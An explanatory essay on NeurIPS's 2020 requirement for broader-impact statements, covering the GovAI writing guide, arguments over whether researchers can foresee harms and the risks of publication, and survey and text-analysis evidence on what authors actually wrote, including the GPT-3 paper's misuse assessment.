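# GovAI Researchers on Impact Statements for AI Research

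## What did NeurIPS ask of authors in 2020, and what did the guide offer them?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. In 2020 NeurIPS first required every submitted paper to include an impact statement, a section on the work's possible effects on society, which it called "broader impact". Authors had few models to follow, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote a guide for them. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor of the international politics of AI at the University of Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018. It was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until 2021, when it became an independent non-profit.

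The rule makes sense only in light of the distinction between harmful research conduct and harmful research impact. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the announcement of a workshop at that year's conference, draws this distinction. Conduct covers what researchers do to people during a study. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2015 study of internet censorship in which researchers gathered data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. Downstream impact arises later, when others use or build on published research. Some of it is misuse, meaning deliberately harmful use. Deborah Raji, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, mentioned a recent conference paper in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to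 account for societal impact* (2020) about an algorithm that generates comments and could spread misinformation on social media. Downstream harm can also occur without malicious intent, since a system that automates a common task can put people out of work by functioning as its designers intended.

Universities already had institutional review boards, which approve studies on human subjects before the work begins and look mainly at the effects on those subjects. Funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation ask about effects on society, but mostly about benefits. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS rule, by comparison, applied to nearly all research, included future applications, and covered harms as well as benefits. But authors submit a paper to a conference after they have finished the research, so a statement can influence what they publish or study next but not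 how they did the work.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review for this purpose was two years old. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained in *It's Time to Do Something*, a blog post from March 2018 that was later archived, that computing researchers routinely advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harm. The twelve authors belonged to a group of computer scientists who had met through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional body. They compared the habit to a medical literature that describes the benefits of treatments but ignores their side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

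Authors were to support each impact with citations rather than merely mention it. They could cite research inside or outside computing or reputable news media, and could put the discussion in a section near the end of the paper. The word "reasonable" was difficult to interpret, so Hecht and colleagues suggested a lenient test to begin with, under which authors should address a relevant harm if it had already received significant media coverage. Reviewers could apply that test easily, but it would do little to bring out harms that nobody had yet noticed.

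Hecht and colleagues also asked for more than disclosure. In their proposal, a researcher who invents a new system for crowdwork, in which many people do small paid tasks online, should ideally design it so that it does not push pay down. Failing that, the researcher should say what law or technology would have to accompany it, such as an adapted minimum wage. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals that seemed likely to do more harm than good even with such measures, arguing that taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. They would still have published a paper that everyone agreed was harmful on balance, but if a researcher persistently chose antisocial projects, they wanted the profession to count that against the researcher in decisions about jobs, tenure and promotion.

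Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that authors already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms are obvious well in advance, as the threat of driverless vehicles to jobs had been. This is a good answer to authors who promise better medicine in their introductions, but it has less force when the paper is a theorem and its author promises nothing. NeurIPS later made an exception for work of roughly that kind. They also expected some authors to copy out boilerplate, which they discouraged but considered better than saying nothing about harm.

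### The rule

NeurIPS announced its requirement in February 2020. In the *Call For Papers* (2020), the organisers asked authors to state the "potential broader impact" of their research, including its ethics and its later consequences for society, and to discuss both good and bad outcomes. They explained elsewhere, in a passage that Prunkl and colleagues quote, that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products.

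The impact statement did not count toward the eight-page limit on content and went on additional pages with the references. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) also provided three sentence openings, for describing a positive impact, a negative impact, and what might follow if the system failed.

Authors could also opt out in writing. Under the FAQ, they could answer "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. The official paper template was looser. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) notes that it allowed any authors who believed the section did not apply to them to say so, whether or not their work was theoretical. The exemption for general work is more questionable than the one for theory, because a method with no particular application in view may turn out to have many, and its effects could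 be among the most far-reaching.

In February, Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that impact statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect authors' anonymity during review. By the summer, NeurIPS wanted them in the submitted versions too and asked reviewers to assess them. Littman had also acknowledged that the norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and would take several conferences to form.

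### Could a statement sink a paper?

NeurIPS gave authors two statements about rejection that were hard to reconcile. In the FAQ, the organisers promised that no submission would be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a submission "for ethical considerations", regardless of its scientific quality. Their examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

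The review form partly reconciles them. In its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), NeurIPS asked reviewers two separate questions. Question 11 was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, to which reviewers could answer "yes", "no" or "only partially". Question 12 was whether the submission raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to flag any paper that did, without letting those concerns affect their score. If the area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would carry out an ethics review. So a paper could be rejected because the project was objectionable, but not solely because its statement was thin or clumsy.

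In a December 2020 blog post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Hullman (2020) described how a candid impact statement could still hurt a paper. A reviewer who would otherwise have missed an ethical problem might learn of it from the statement and flag the paper. NeurIPS could truthfully say that it had not rejected the paper for its statement, yet the statement would have "handed over the matches that started the fire". Hullman reasoned that an author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot was slightly safer saying nothing. This is a serious weakness in the design, because the people best placed to warn of a harm had a reason to keep it to themselves.

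Many authors seem to have been unsure what was expected of them. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. Almost 90% of those who had submitted thought it was unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate. The sample was small and came from an open online survey, so the exact share is unreliable, but the official documents make the confusion easy to believe.

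Only thirteen papers reached an ethics review, according to the program chairs, who ran the selection of papers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes their account at length. The chairs had invited 22 ethics reviewers with backgrounds in fields such as AI policy and fairness, who saw only papers that technical reviewers had both flagged and rated highly. The chairs rejected four of the thirteen on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to revise the impact section thoroughly so that it discussed risks and mitigations more clearly, and others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs did not say what happened to the other two, which presumably went through unchanged.

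Abuhamad and Rheault put the number of submissions at over 9,000, and Prunkl and colleagues put it at over 11,000. Either way, fewer than one paper in 600 had an ethics review. The thirteen papers reviewed were not necessarily all the ethically doubtful ones that NeurIPS received, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews did not get an ethics review. The reasons for the four rejections are also unclear. The post on Computational Complexity says there may have been legitimate grounds, such as a breach of professional ethics, but warns of a fine line between rejecting papers on such grounds and rejecting them because one dislikes their questions or results.

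The chairs were lenient about missing statements. According to figures that Hullman reproduces, about 9% of submissions had no impact section, and the chairs rejected none of them for the omission. They required the section only in the final versions of accepted papers. But NeurIPS was stricter about harmful work than Hecht and colleagues, whose 2018 proposal would have allowed publication of even papers that did more harm than good.

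### The guide

Authors who wanted help writing their statements could use *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (2020). Carolyn Ashurst, the first author, wrote it with Markus Anderljung, Carina Prunkl, Jan Leike, Yarin Gal, Toby Shevlane and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. The account of the guide below is based on GovAI's summary and other writers' descriptions, not on its full text.

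The guide was unofficial and did not bind authors or reviewers. In GovAI's summary, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues hoped that assessing impact could, over time, make machine learning researchers more expert in technology governance, which means steering how a technology develops and how people use it. They also hoped it would connect them with other researchers and policymakers. If that is the purpose, writing even a mediocre statement may be useful practice for an author, and the statements from a single year can show only part of what the exercise was meant to achieve.

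According to descriptions of the guide, it offers authors a set of guiding questions, an "Impact Stack" for thinking through the layers of a work's impact, and example statements. The organisers of ACM IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, were still recommending the guide in 2024. They say its authors wrote the examples for several NeurIPS papers that were already in print.

The guide's examples probably met the greatest need. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most in preparing a statement, 92% of respondents chose examples, and guidelines came second. The NeurIPS FAQ pointed to just one example, a section of a paper by Gillick and colleagues. The guide's examples could show authors what a thoughtful statement looked like, but not whether it was safe to submit one, because no paper's acceptance had depended on them.

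Brent Hecht, the first author of the 2018 proposal, also published suggestions for NeurIPS authors in 2020. They were shorter than the guide, and the passage Hullman quotes is more about judging impact statements than writing them. Hecht thought reviewers should assess how rigorously authors disclose a submission's impacts, rather than mark it up or down for the impacts themselves, and should be generous while norms develop. This told authors what standard to expect, at least if reviewers followed it. The guide's questions and layered scheme would have been more help to an author who didn't know where to begin.

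In its FAQ, NeurIPS recommended a blog post from GovAI along with Hecht's white paper and blog post. This supports reports that NeurIPS linked to both the guide and Hecht's suggestions. Abuhamad and Rheault, however, wrote that NeurIPS gave no specific guidelines beyond a reference to Hecht's suggestions, and treated the guide as the separate work of "a group of researchers". NeurIPS added to the FAQ as questions arose and last updated it on 15 October 2020, four months after the deadline for papers, so the link to GovAI may have come too late for some authors' first drafts.

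Five of the guide's authors, Prunkl, Ashurst, Anderljung, Leike and Dafoe, later wrote the Perspective with Helena Webb of Oxford's computer science department. It is a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* weighing the rule's risks and benefits. Of the guide's seven authors, only Ashurst worked on the evaluation, in which she and other colleagues collected and analysed the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings.

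## Can researchers foresee the effects of their work, and should they be asked to?

In the Perspective, Prunkl and colleagues made a conditional case for the NeurIPS rule. A method's developers know it in detail, so they are well placed to anticipate its likely applications and spot the technical limits that could make those applications fail. If they write this down when they publish, others learn of a possible harm sooner. Regulation usually lags well behind a disruptive technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Early warning gives researchers, companies and governments more time to prevent harm instead of repairing it.

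Prunkl and colleagues grouped the benefits they hoped for under four headings:

- **Anticipation:** statements could point to risks, limitations and opportunities that would otherwise have escaped attention.
- **Action:** a researcher could look for a remedy or change direction, a policymaker could legislate before the harm occurs, and the public could press companies for better products.
- **Reflection and awareness:** researchers who had grappled with the question might choose different projects, with more thought for the people most at risk from downstream applications.
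- **Coordination:** statements read together could reveal where the field agrees about a risk, which helps policymakers, and where it needs more discussion.

Some of these benefits do not require good forecasts. An author may learn something from trying to predict impacts, even if the prediction is poor, but a policymaker who acts on a poor prediction may do the wrong thing. Coordination also requires candour, because authors who copy one another's statements would appear to agree when they do not.

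### What researchers know

The claim that researchers can anticipate applications is weakest for general methods. Prunkl and colleagues concede that the later uses of foundational research are notoriously hard to foresee, and that a single machine learning technique may have a very wide range of uses. An author who predicts the application correctly must still work out its effects on society. This is difficult even for the social scientists and ethicists who specialise in it, and computer scientists usually have no training in it. Prunkl and colleagues compare this to making ethicists state whether a computationally feasible method exists for implementing fairness, which few people would think appropriate.

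Interviews with computer scientists suggest that good intentions do not make up for a lack of training. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, spoke to 20 researchers at North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Eighteen could describe unintended consequences of their own research. One had released a prototype expecting little interest, but members of the public submitted over a million inputs that exposed its faults. Some interviewees thought their work needed less scrutiny because it was meant to do good. All 20 did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, so considering its consequences should have been easier for them than for a theorist.

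The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, had already piloted this kind of forecast in a call for proposals on using nanoscience to capture carbon. *Responsible Innovation* (Owen and Goldberg, 2010) reports that applicants had to submit a risk register covering possible effects on health, the environment and society, as well as ethical concerns. Peer reviewers assessed the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion, according to EPSRC's summary of a workshop on the pilot (EPSRC, 2010). Applicants were therefore making forecasts before they had begun the research, and with funding at stake.

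Their answers were still narrow. Most of the risks they listed were to the researchers' own health, for instance while making and handling nanoparticles. Few applicants identified wider environmental effects, and none identified future effects on society. Owen and Goldberg connect this with the unpredictability of innovation, since the applicants kept to risks they could identify and manage with reasonable certainty. In interviews that Prunkl and colleagues cite, applicants said they lacked guidance on how to assess impact and felt "out of their depth".

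The applicants who did better included investigators from outside engineering and nanoscience, and planned to look for effects as the research went on, through technology assessment and in some cases public engagement. This was a single funding call, and applicants who recruited outside experts may already have cared more about the effects of their work, so the pilot cannot establish how much the experts contributed.

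It does support a modest version of the argument for impact statements. Researchers have some of the knowledge needed for a forecast, such as what their method can do, where it fails and what would improve it. Other people know more about how institutions would use it, or whom it might hurt. Researchers may not be able to forecast misuse unaided, but they know enough to justify asking them to contribute. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, however, 84% of those who had submitted a paper in 2020 wrote the statement only with their co-authors, and a large majority spent less than two hours on it.

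### Publication and misuse

Even an author who correctly foresees a harmful use may not know whether publishing the research makes that harm more likely. Two GovAI researchers who later co-wrote the guide, Shevlane and Dafoe, had studied this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked when a publication helps attackers, who would misuse the research, more than defenders, who would protect people from misuse.

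How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge or got it from one another anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people of moderate ability, who can use a paper but could not have produced the result themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". It varies with what the researchers release: a scientific insight may help a highly capable group, code helps less skilled users, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

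The same two considerations apply to defenders, but three others matter too: how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and distribute the patch over the internet, so disclosure often helps defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

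Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse was more like the locks. Because AI can imitate people, its misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people recognising colleagues by their voices. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on telephone calls might require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so this was not a general argument for secrecy.

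The contrast with software has since become less clear. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI tools now find software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives figures from Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic offers its models to security researchers. Of 5,276 validated flaws in the project's public ledger, 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers and were awaiting a fix, and only 217 counted as fixed. The backlog may overstate the danger, since the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. But quick patching was a large part of the reason to expect disclosure to favour defenders, and that reason is weaker when maintainers cannot keep up. An author writing an impact statement in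 2020 could hardly have foreseen that AI tools would find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) later expressed part of the framework mathematically, modelling the release of AI systems that anyone can download. Suppose a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If the system is worth *q* to the group, immediate release therefore adds an expected *q*e<sup>−λt</sup> to what the group can do at that date. At Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the expected gain after one year is about 39% of the system's value for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so withholding it would hold defenders back more.

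The result changes for opportunistic attackers, who may have no other route to the technology and so gain almost its full value from release. Commey does not conclude that release is generally better, and the rates are assumed, not measured. The model is about finished systems, but a researcher publishing a paper would also have to estimate how soon each group could manage without it. Researchers can say how much skill their method requires, but they are much less likely to know what criminals or foreign intelligence services already have.

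The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even well-intentioned defensive research may increase risks, and it lists how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

A single paper may also be the wrong thing to assess. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that its output was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Later models had already begun to remove that limitation by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. They recommended judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. They also rejected the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result, because every group could say so, and argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Delegates at the EPSRC workshop had similarly thought that risk registers should cover a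 research programme rather than an individual project. NeurIPS asked for a statement with each paper, which makes it difficult to assess research this broadly, though an author could still discuss the line of research the paper belongs to.

### Candour and timing

An author who foresees a serious harm may decide not to mention it. Prunkl and colleagues note that researchers already face pressure to emphasise the benefits of their work, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down its risks. Authors may also sincerely underestimate a danger they would rather not find. And writing a good statement takes time that would do more for their chances of acceptance if they spent it improving the paper. If the resulting statement lists only minor risks, it might give readers a false sense of security.

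Timing limits what even a candid impact statement can achieve. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with three older forms of oversight. They distinguished "narrow" impacts, which come from the research process itself, from "broad" impacts, which include those of future applications.

| Who asks | Research covered | Scope of impacts | Direction of impacts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
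| NeurIPS in 2020 | All, except very theoretical work | Broad | Positive and negative | Late |
| Institutional review boards | Human subjects | Narrow | Positive and negative | Early |
| Other computing conferences (ACM) | Varies | Narrow | Positive and negative | Late |
| Funding bodies | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

None of the four covers broad harms early, when researchers can most easily change their plans. Do and colleagues point out that the federal rule governing review boards in the United States bars them from considering a study's wider effects on society. Several of their interviewees nevertheless relied on the boards to catch such harms.

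In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined how often an ethical objection raised as late as peer review changes the research. They compared 446 papers submitted to another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the versions that the authors later made public. Reviewers had flagged all 446 on ethical grounds, and all were rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors made no observable change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing information that identified people.

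The study may miss projects that authors abandoned because of an objection, and it covers reviewers' complaints, not authors' own statements. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that a paragraph written just before a deadline will change the work it describes. The statement may still influence an author's next project or warn other people, and the case for asking for one at submission has to rest mostly on those effects.

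Stanford University has tried asking researchers earlier, before they receive funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe an Ethics and Society Review that works with researchers to reduce the harm their projects might do to society. Researchers must complete the review before they can receive money from one of the university's major AI funding programmes. According to *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on harmful uses of language technology, the trial of this review influenced the resulting proposals. The review addresses the problem of timing and gives researchers some outside help, but a university's funding condition doesn't apply to research that companies fund themselves, whereas a conference can question everyone who wants to publish there.

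Prunkl and colleagues also worried that impact statements could themselves do harm. A short section might give the impression that its author can fully anticipate the consequences of the research. That would trivialise ethics and governance, which require theory and careful study of evidence. Shallow assessments might become more common than rigorous ones. The rule might also imply that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work, although reducing harm usually takes many people with different knowledge.

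A separate section can also make ethics look like an afterthought. The national funder UK Research and Innovation dropped its "Pathways to Impact" requirement because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. Some NeurIPS authors were already dismissive of impact statements, and one respondent told Abuhamad and Rheault, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Prunkl and colleagues feared that in the worst case such irritation could turn researchers against responsible research in general.

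### The recommendations

Prunkl and colleagues did not think these problems insurmountable. They made tentative suggestions in four groups for conferences that chose to have a requirement.

For transparency, the GovAI researchers wanted conference organisers to explain what impact statements were for. NeurIPS had not made clear whether it mainly wanted to predict harm, catch unethical research or encourage authors to reflect, and a statement that served one of these purposes might fail at another. The researchers also wanted organisers to explain how long the statements should be, what they should cover and how reviewers would assess them. Established benchmarks would make those assessments more consistent. Review boards have reached widely varying decisions even within their narrower remit, so a conference could expect at least as much disagreement about effects on society.

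Their suggestions on **guidance** included training and example statements for authors, assessment criteria for reviewers, and a pool of ethics experts whom researchers could consult. They warned that very prescriptive guidance might produce boilerplate, and that too little would lead to poor statements. The pool of experts seems the most promising of these measures, given how the better applicants in the nanoscience pilot approached the task.

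To give authors an incentive to write good impact statements, the GovAI researchers favoured making the statements part of peer review, with help from outside specialists. Conferences could even treat an unsatisfactory statement as grounds for rejection. They could also give prizes for good statements and encourage authors to cite them. The threat of rejection would make authors put in more effort, but it might also make them more guarded. Assessing every statement would also add to the work of NeurIPS reviewers, who were already under strain.

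In the fourth group, **deliberation**, Prunkl and colleagues called for public discussion of whether the requirement was working. They wanted organisers or independent researchers to publish data on the quality of the statements, whether employers' interests appeared to influence them, and what researchers thought of the rule. They also wanted the community to find ways to reduce the legal and reputational consequences of admitting a risk, which would address one of the main obstacles to candour, but they did not say how.

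None of the suggestions would move the assessment to an earlier stage of research. Prunkl and colleagues left open whether other forms of governance might work better. They said a conference should introduce or keep a requirement only if continuing deliberation finds that the benefits outweigh the risks and costs. They did not say how large the benefits would have to be. The data they asked for could show whether authors wrote good statements and accepted the requirement, but not whether the statements had prevented any harm.

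## What did authors write when a statement was required?

Prunkl and colleagues had asked for public data on the quality of impact statements, and Ashurst and colleagues supplied some with their evaluation. They released it as a preprint in November 2021 and published it at a conference in June 2022. Their dataset contains the text of each statement, the authors' institutions and countries, and the subject area the authors chose at submission. The dataset and code are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

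Most of the analysis was automatic. To find the opt-outs, the team assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, and read the remaining 361 by hand. They counted words to analyze topics and tone. These methods let them cover every paper, but nobody judged whether an author's predictions were sensible. The team notes that you can't judge a statement's quality from its length.

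### How much did authors write?

Ashurst and colleagues classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs. Some were hard to classify. One author wrote that the method "brings risk" without elaborating, and others implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real-world applications. The team marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11% if they had counted all of them. They would not have counted an author who took more than 60 words to explain why there was nothing to discuss, so the real opt-out rate may be slightly higher.

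The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few were very long. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest was 4,337 words. Some authors may have followed the example that NeurIPS recommended in its FAQ, which was 191 words long. But busy people with no minimum length to meet would probably write a short paragraph anyway.

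Subject area made the largest difference:

| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimization together account for about a sixth of the papers and over two fifths of the opt-outs. NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work, but three quarters of the theorists still wrote something. Ashurst and colleagues count this as a sign of engagement. Theorists may also have been cautious, since reviewers had to say whether each paper addressed its impact adequately and might not have accepted "not applicable".

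Among applications papers, impact statements averaged 265 words in health and 166 in computer vision, even though computer vision is the basis of facial recognition. Statements from universities and companies differed little in length. Statements averaged 182 words in papers with only American affiliations and 135 in papers with only Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ between the two countries, but also that authors who find English harder may write less. Because of that second possibility, length is a poor guide to how much either group cared.

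All these figures describe the final versions of accepted papers. Most submissions were rejected, and their statements may have been better or worse than the published ones. Authors who had submitted a paper without a statement had to add one before publication, and some of the shortest statements may have been written then.

### What did they write about?

The most frequent words were technical ones such as "learning" and "data". Among words for particular social concerns, "bias", "biases" and "fairness" appeared 884 times in total, and "robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" appeared 865 times. (A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when someone tampers with them.) The most frequent single word for a social concern was "privacy", which appeared 403 times. "Safety" appeared 202 times.

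Such totals can mislead, because one long statement about bias can add as many occurrences as a dozen short ones. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos avoided this problem in a 2021 study by reading a sample of 300 statements and recording the themes in each. According to Ashurst and colleagues, they found bias in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. These themes come in the same order in the grouped word counts, so the crude method of counting words seems to have worked reasonably well for topics.

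Even the most common concern appeared in only about a quarter of the statements. The environment and interpretability (how far people can understand what a system is doing) each came up in 10%. Labour came up in just 6%, although Hecht and colleagues had used the loss of driving jobs as an example of a harm that was obvious years ahead.

Ashurst and colleagues argue that these patterns are useful because they show which harms the field recognises and, by omission, which it neglects. This is evidence for coordination, one of the benefits Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for. It is little help in judging another, anticipation, because a warning that nobody else had thought of would appear in only one of the 1,898 statements, and a list of frequent words would not include it.

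The statements also came from a narrow group of authors. Two thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, ten had one in South America, and three had one in Africa. More than 28% had an author at Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. If researchers at a few of these institutions share a blind spot, or an interest in leaving something out, that could greatly affect the whole collection.

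To measure tone, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements, leaving out negated uses. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". The averages for "strength" and "limitation" were 1.3 and 0.6, and only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation".

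The team rightly calls this a "crude proxy". An author who expects a method to be used in healthcare probably means that as a benefit, but may not use any word for "positive". Machine learning researchers also use "positive" and "negative" in technical senses, as when they train a system on positive and negative examples. A difference of one word per statement would be weak evidence by itself. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos offer better evidence. They read statements and found that some authors left out negative effects, some declared that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed only the consequences for their own technical field.

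### The GPT-3 statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, about 25 times the average. The paper presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, and it won one of the conference's best paper awards. Including the statement raises the mean for the 35 papers on language from 223 words to 340, but raises the mean for the whole conference by only about two words.

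Brown and colleagues' statement covers misuse, fairness and energy use. For misuse, they consider what people could do with the model, who might do it, and what incentives those people would have. They borrow from security risk assessment, in which analysts identify threats and then combine the likelihood of each with its impact.

Brown and colleagues list harmful uses including misinformation, spam, fraudulent academic essays and phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords. Many of these activities depend on people who can write well enough, so a model that writes convincingly could make them easier and more effective. People already had difficulty telling several paragraphs of GPT-3's output from human writing, which Brown and colleagues call "a concerning milestone".

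They then looked for evidence that anyone was trying. To track people with low or moderate skills, they monitored forums and chat groups that discuss misinformation tactics, malware and fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after OpenAI first released GPT-2 in 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. The discussion tended to follow media coverage. They concluded that the threat from this group was not immediate, but could become so with much more reliable models.

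Highly skilled groups, such as those with state backing, rarely discuss their operations publicly. Brown and colleagues therefore consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in operations since GPT-2. The assessment was that language models might not yet be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their content were immature.

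Brown and colleagues stress cost and ease of use as incentives for misuse. Phishing is popular because it is cheap and takes little effort, and a language model could make it cheaper. But a disinformation bot that is coherent 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how widely its operator can use it. They expect that researchers will eventually build models that are consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more.

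Brown and colleagues' forecast is much better than a bare mention of "possible misuse" because they give evidence that the risk was low at the time and name the technical change that would raise it. Language models have since become far more reliable and easier to steer, so that was the right change to watch for. The statement is weaker on remedies. Brown and colleagues say they hope to work on mitigation research and prototypes and to coordinate with other developers, but they don't go into detail.

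The other two parts, on fairness and energy, also contain measurements. Brown and colleagues tested 388 occupations and found that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with one for a woman. They ran similar tests for race and religion, and described all of this analysis as preliminary. They acknowledged that training GPT-3 took several thousand units of computation, compared with tens for a GPT-2 model, but estimated that the trained model could generate 100 pages of text using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

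OpenAI had enough staff to analyse the ethical impacts of GPT-3 thoroughly. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" had 31 authors, and according to its list of contributions, Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed the threat of malicious use, Sandhini Agarwal studied fairness, and Jack Clark led the work on ethical impacts. Few university groups could spare anyone for such work. It is also unclear how much the NeurIPS rule influenced the paper's discussion of impacts, since OpenAI had already held back versions of GPT-2 over worries about misuse and might have published a similar discussion anyway.

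In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published, all four reviewers praised the paper's discussion of impact or misuse. One thought it could have made a "great NeurIPS paper in itself". Another wanted more of it in the main text, and suggested moving some experimental results to the appendix to make room. The candour that Hullman had thought risky does not seem to have hurt this paper. But the reviewers were mostly enthusiastic about the results as well, and a borderline paper might not get the same reception.

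### How did authors approach the task?

Most authors gave the statement far less attention. Of the 37 respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey who had submitted a paper, just under half spent less than an hour on the statement, and almost half said it was not challenging.

More than three quarters of those who had submitted believed that the statements had not been considered at all. If they were right, it was rational to spend little time on a statement. Most of those who spent less than an hour had their papers accepted. Respondents who sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections, but only six of the 37 did anything other than write the statement with their co-authors, so this could easily be chance.

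Some respondents felt unqualified to assess their work's effects, and some theorists thought the exercise was pure speculation. One respondent said, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Others valued having to think the question through. Respondents were divided over whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 56% disagreeing and 44% agreeing. Theorists were just as divided as the rest.

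Nearly all respondents wanted examples, but one predicted that the statements would become a formality once authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Examples may show conscientious authors what to aim for, but may also let reluctant authors avoid thinking for themselves.

Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether their respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The survey is most useful for explaining why some statements in the proceedings are short, since it shows that many authors had little time to write them and little reason to expect a reward for doing so.

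### The three lessons

Ashurst and colleagues drew three lessons from the statements, the first about **incentives**. NeurIPS required the section but set no standard of quality, and authors gained little by doing it well. Ashurst and colleagues argue that the process in many ways encouraged minimal engagement. The short statements and the survey both fit this explanation, but they do not show that stronger incentives would have produced better statements, because no group of authors faced stronger incentives.

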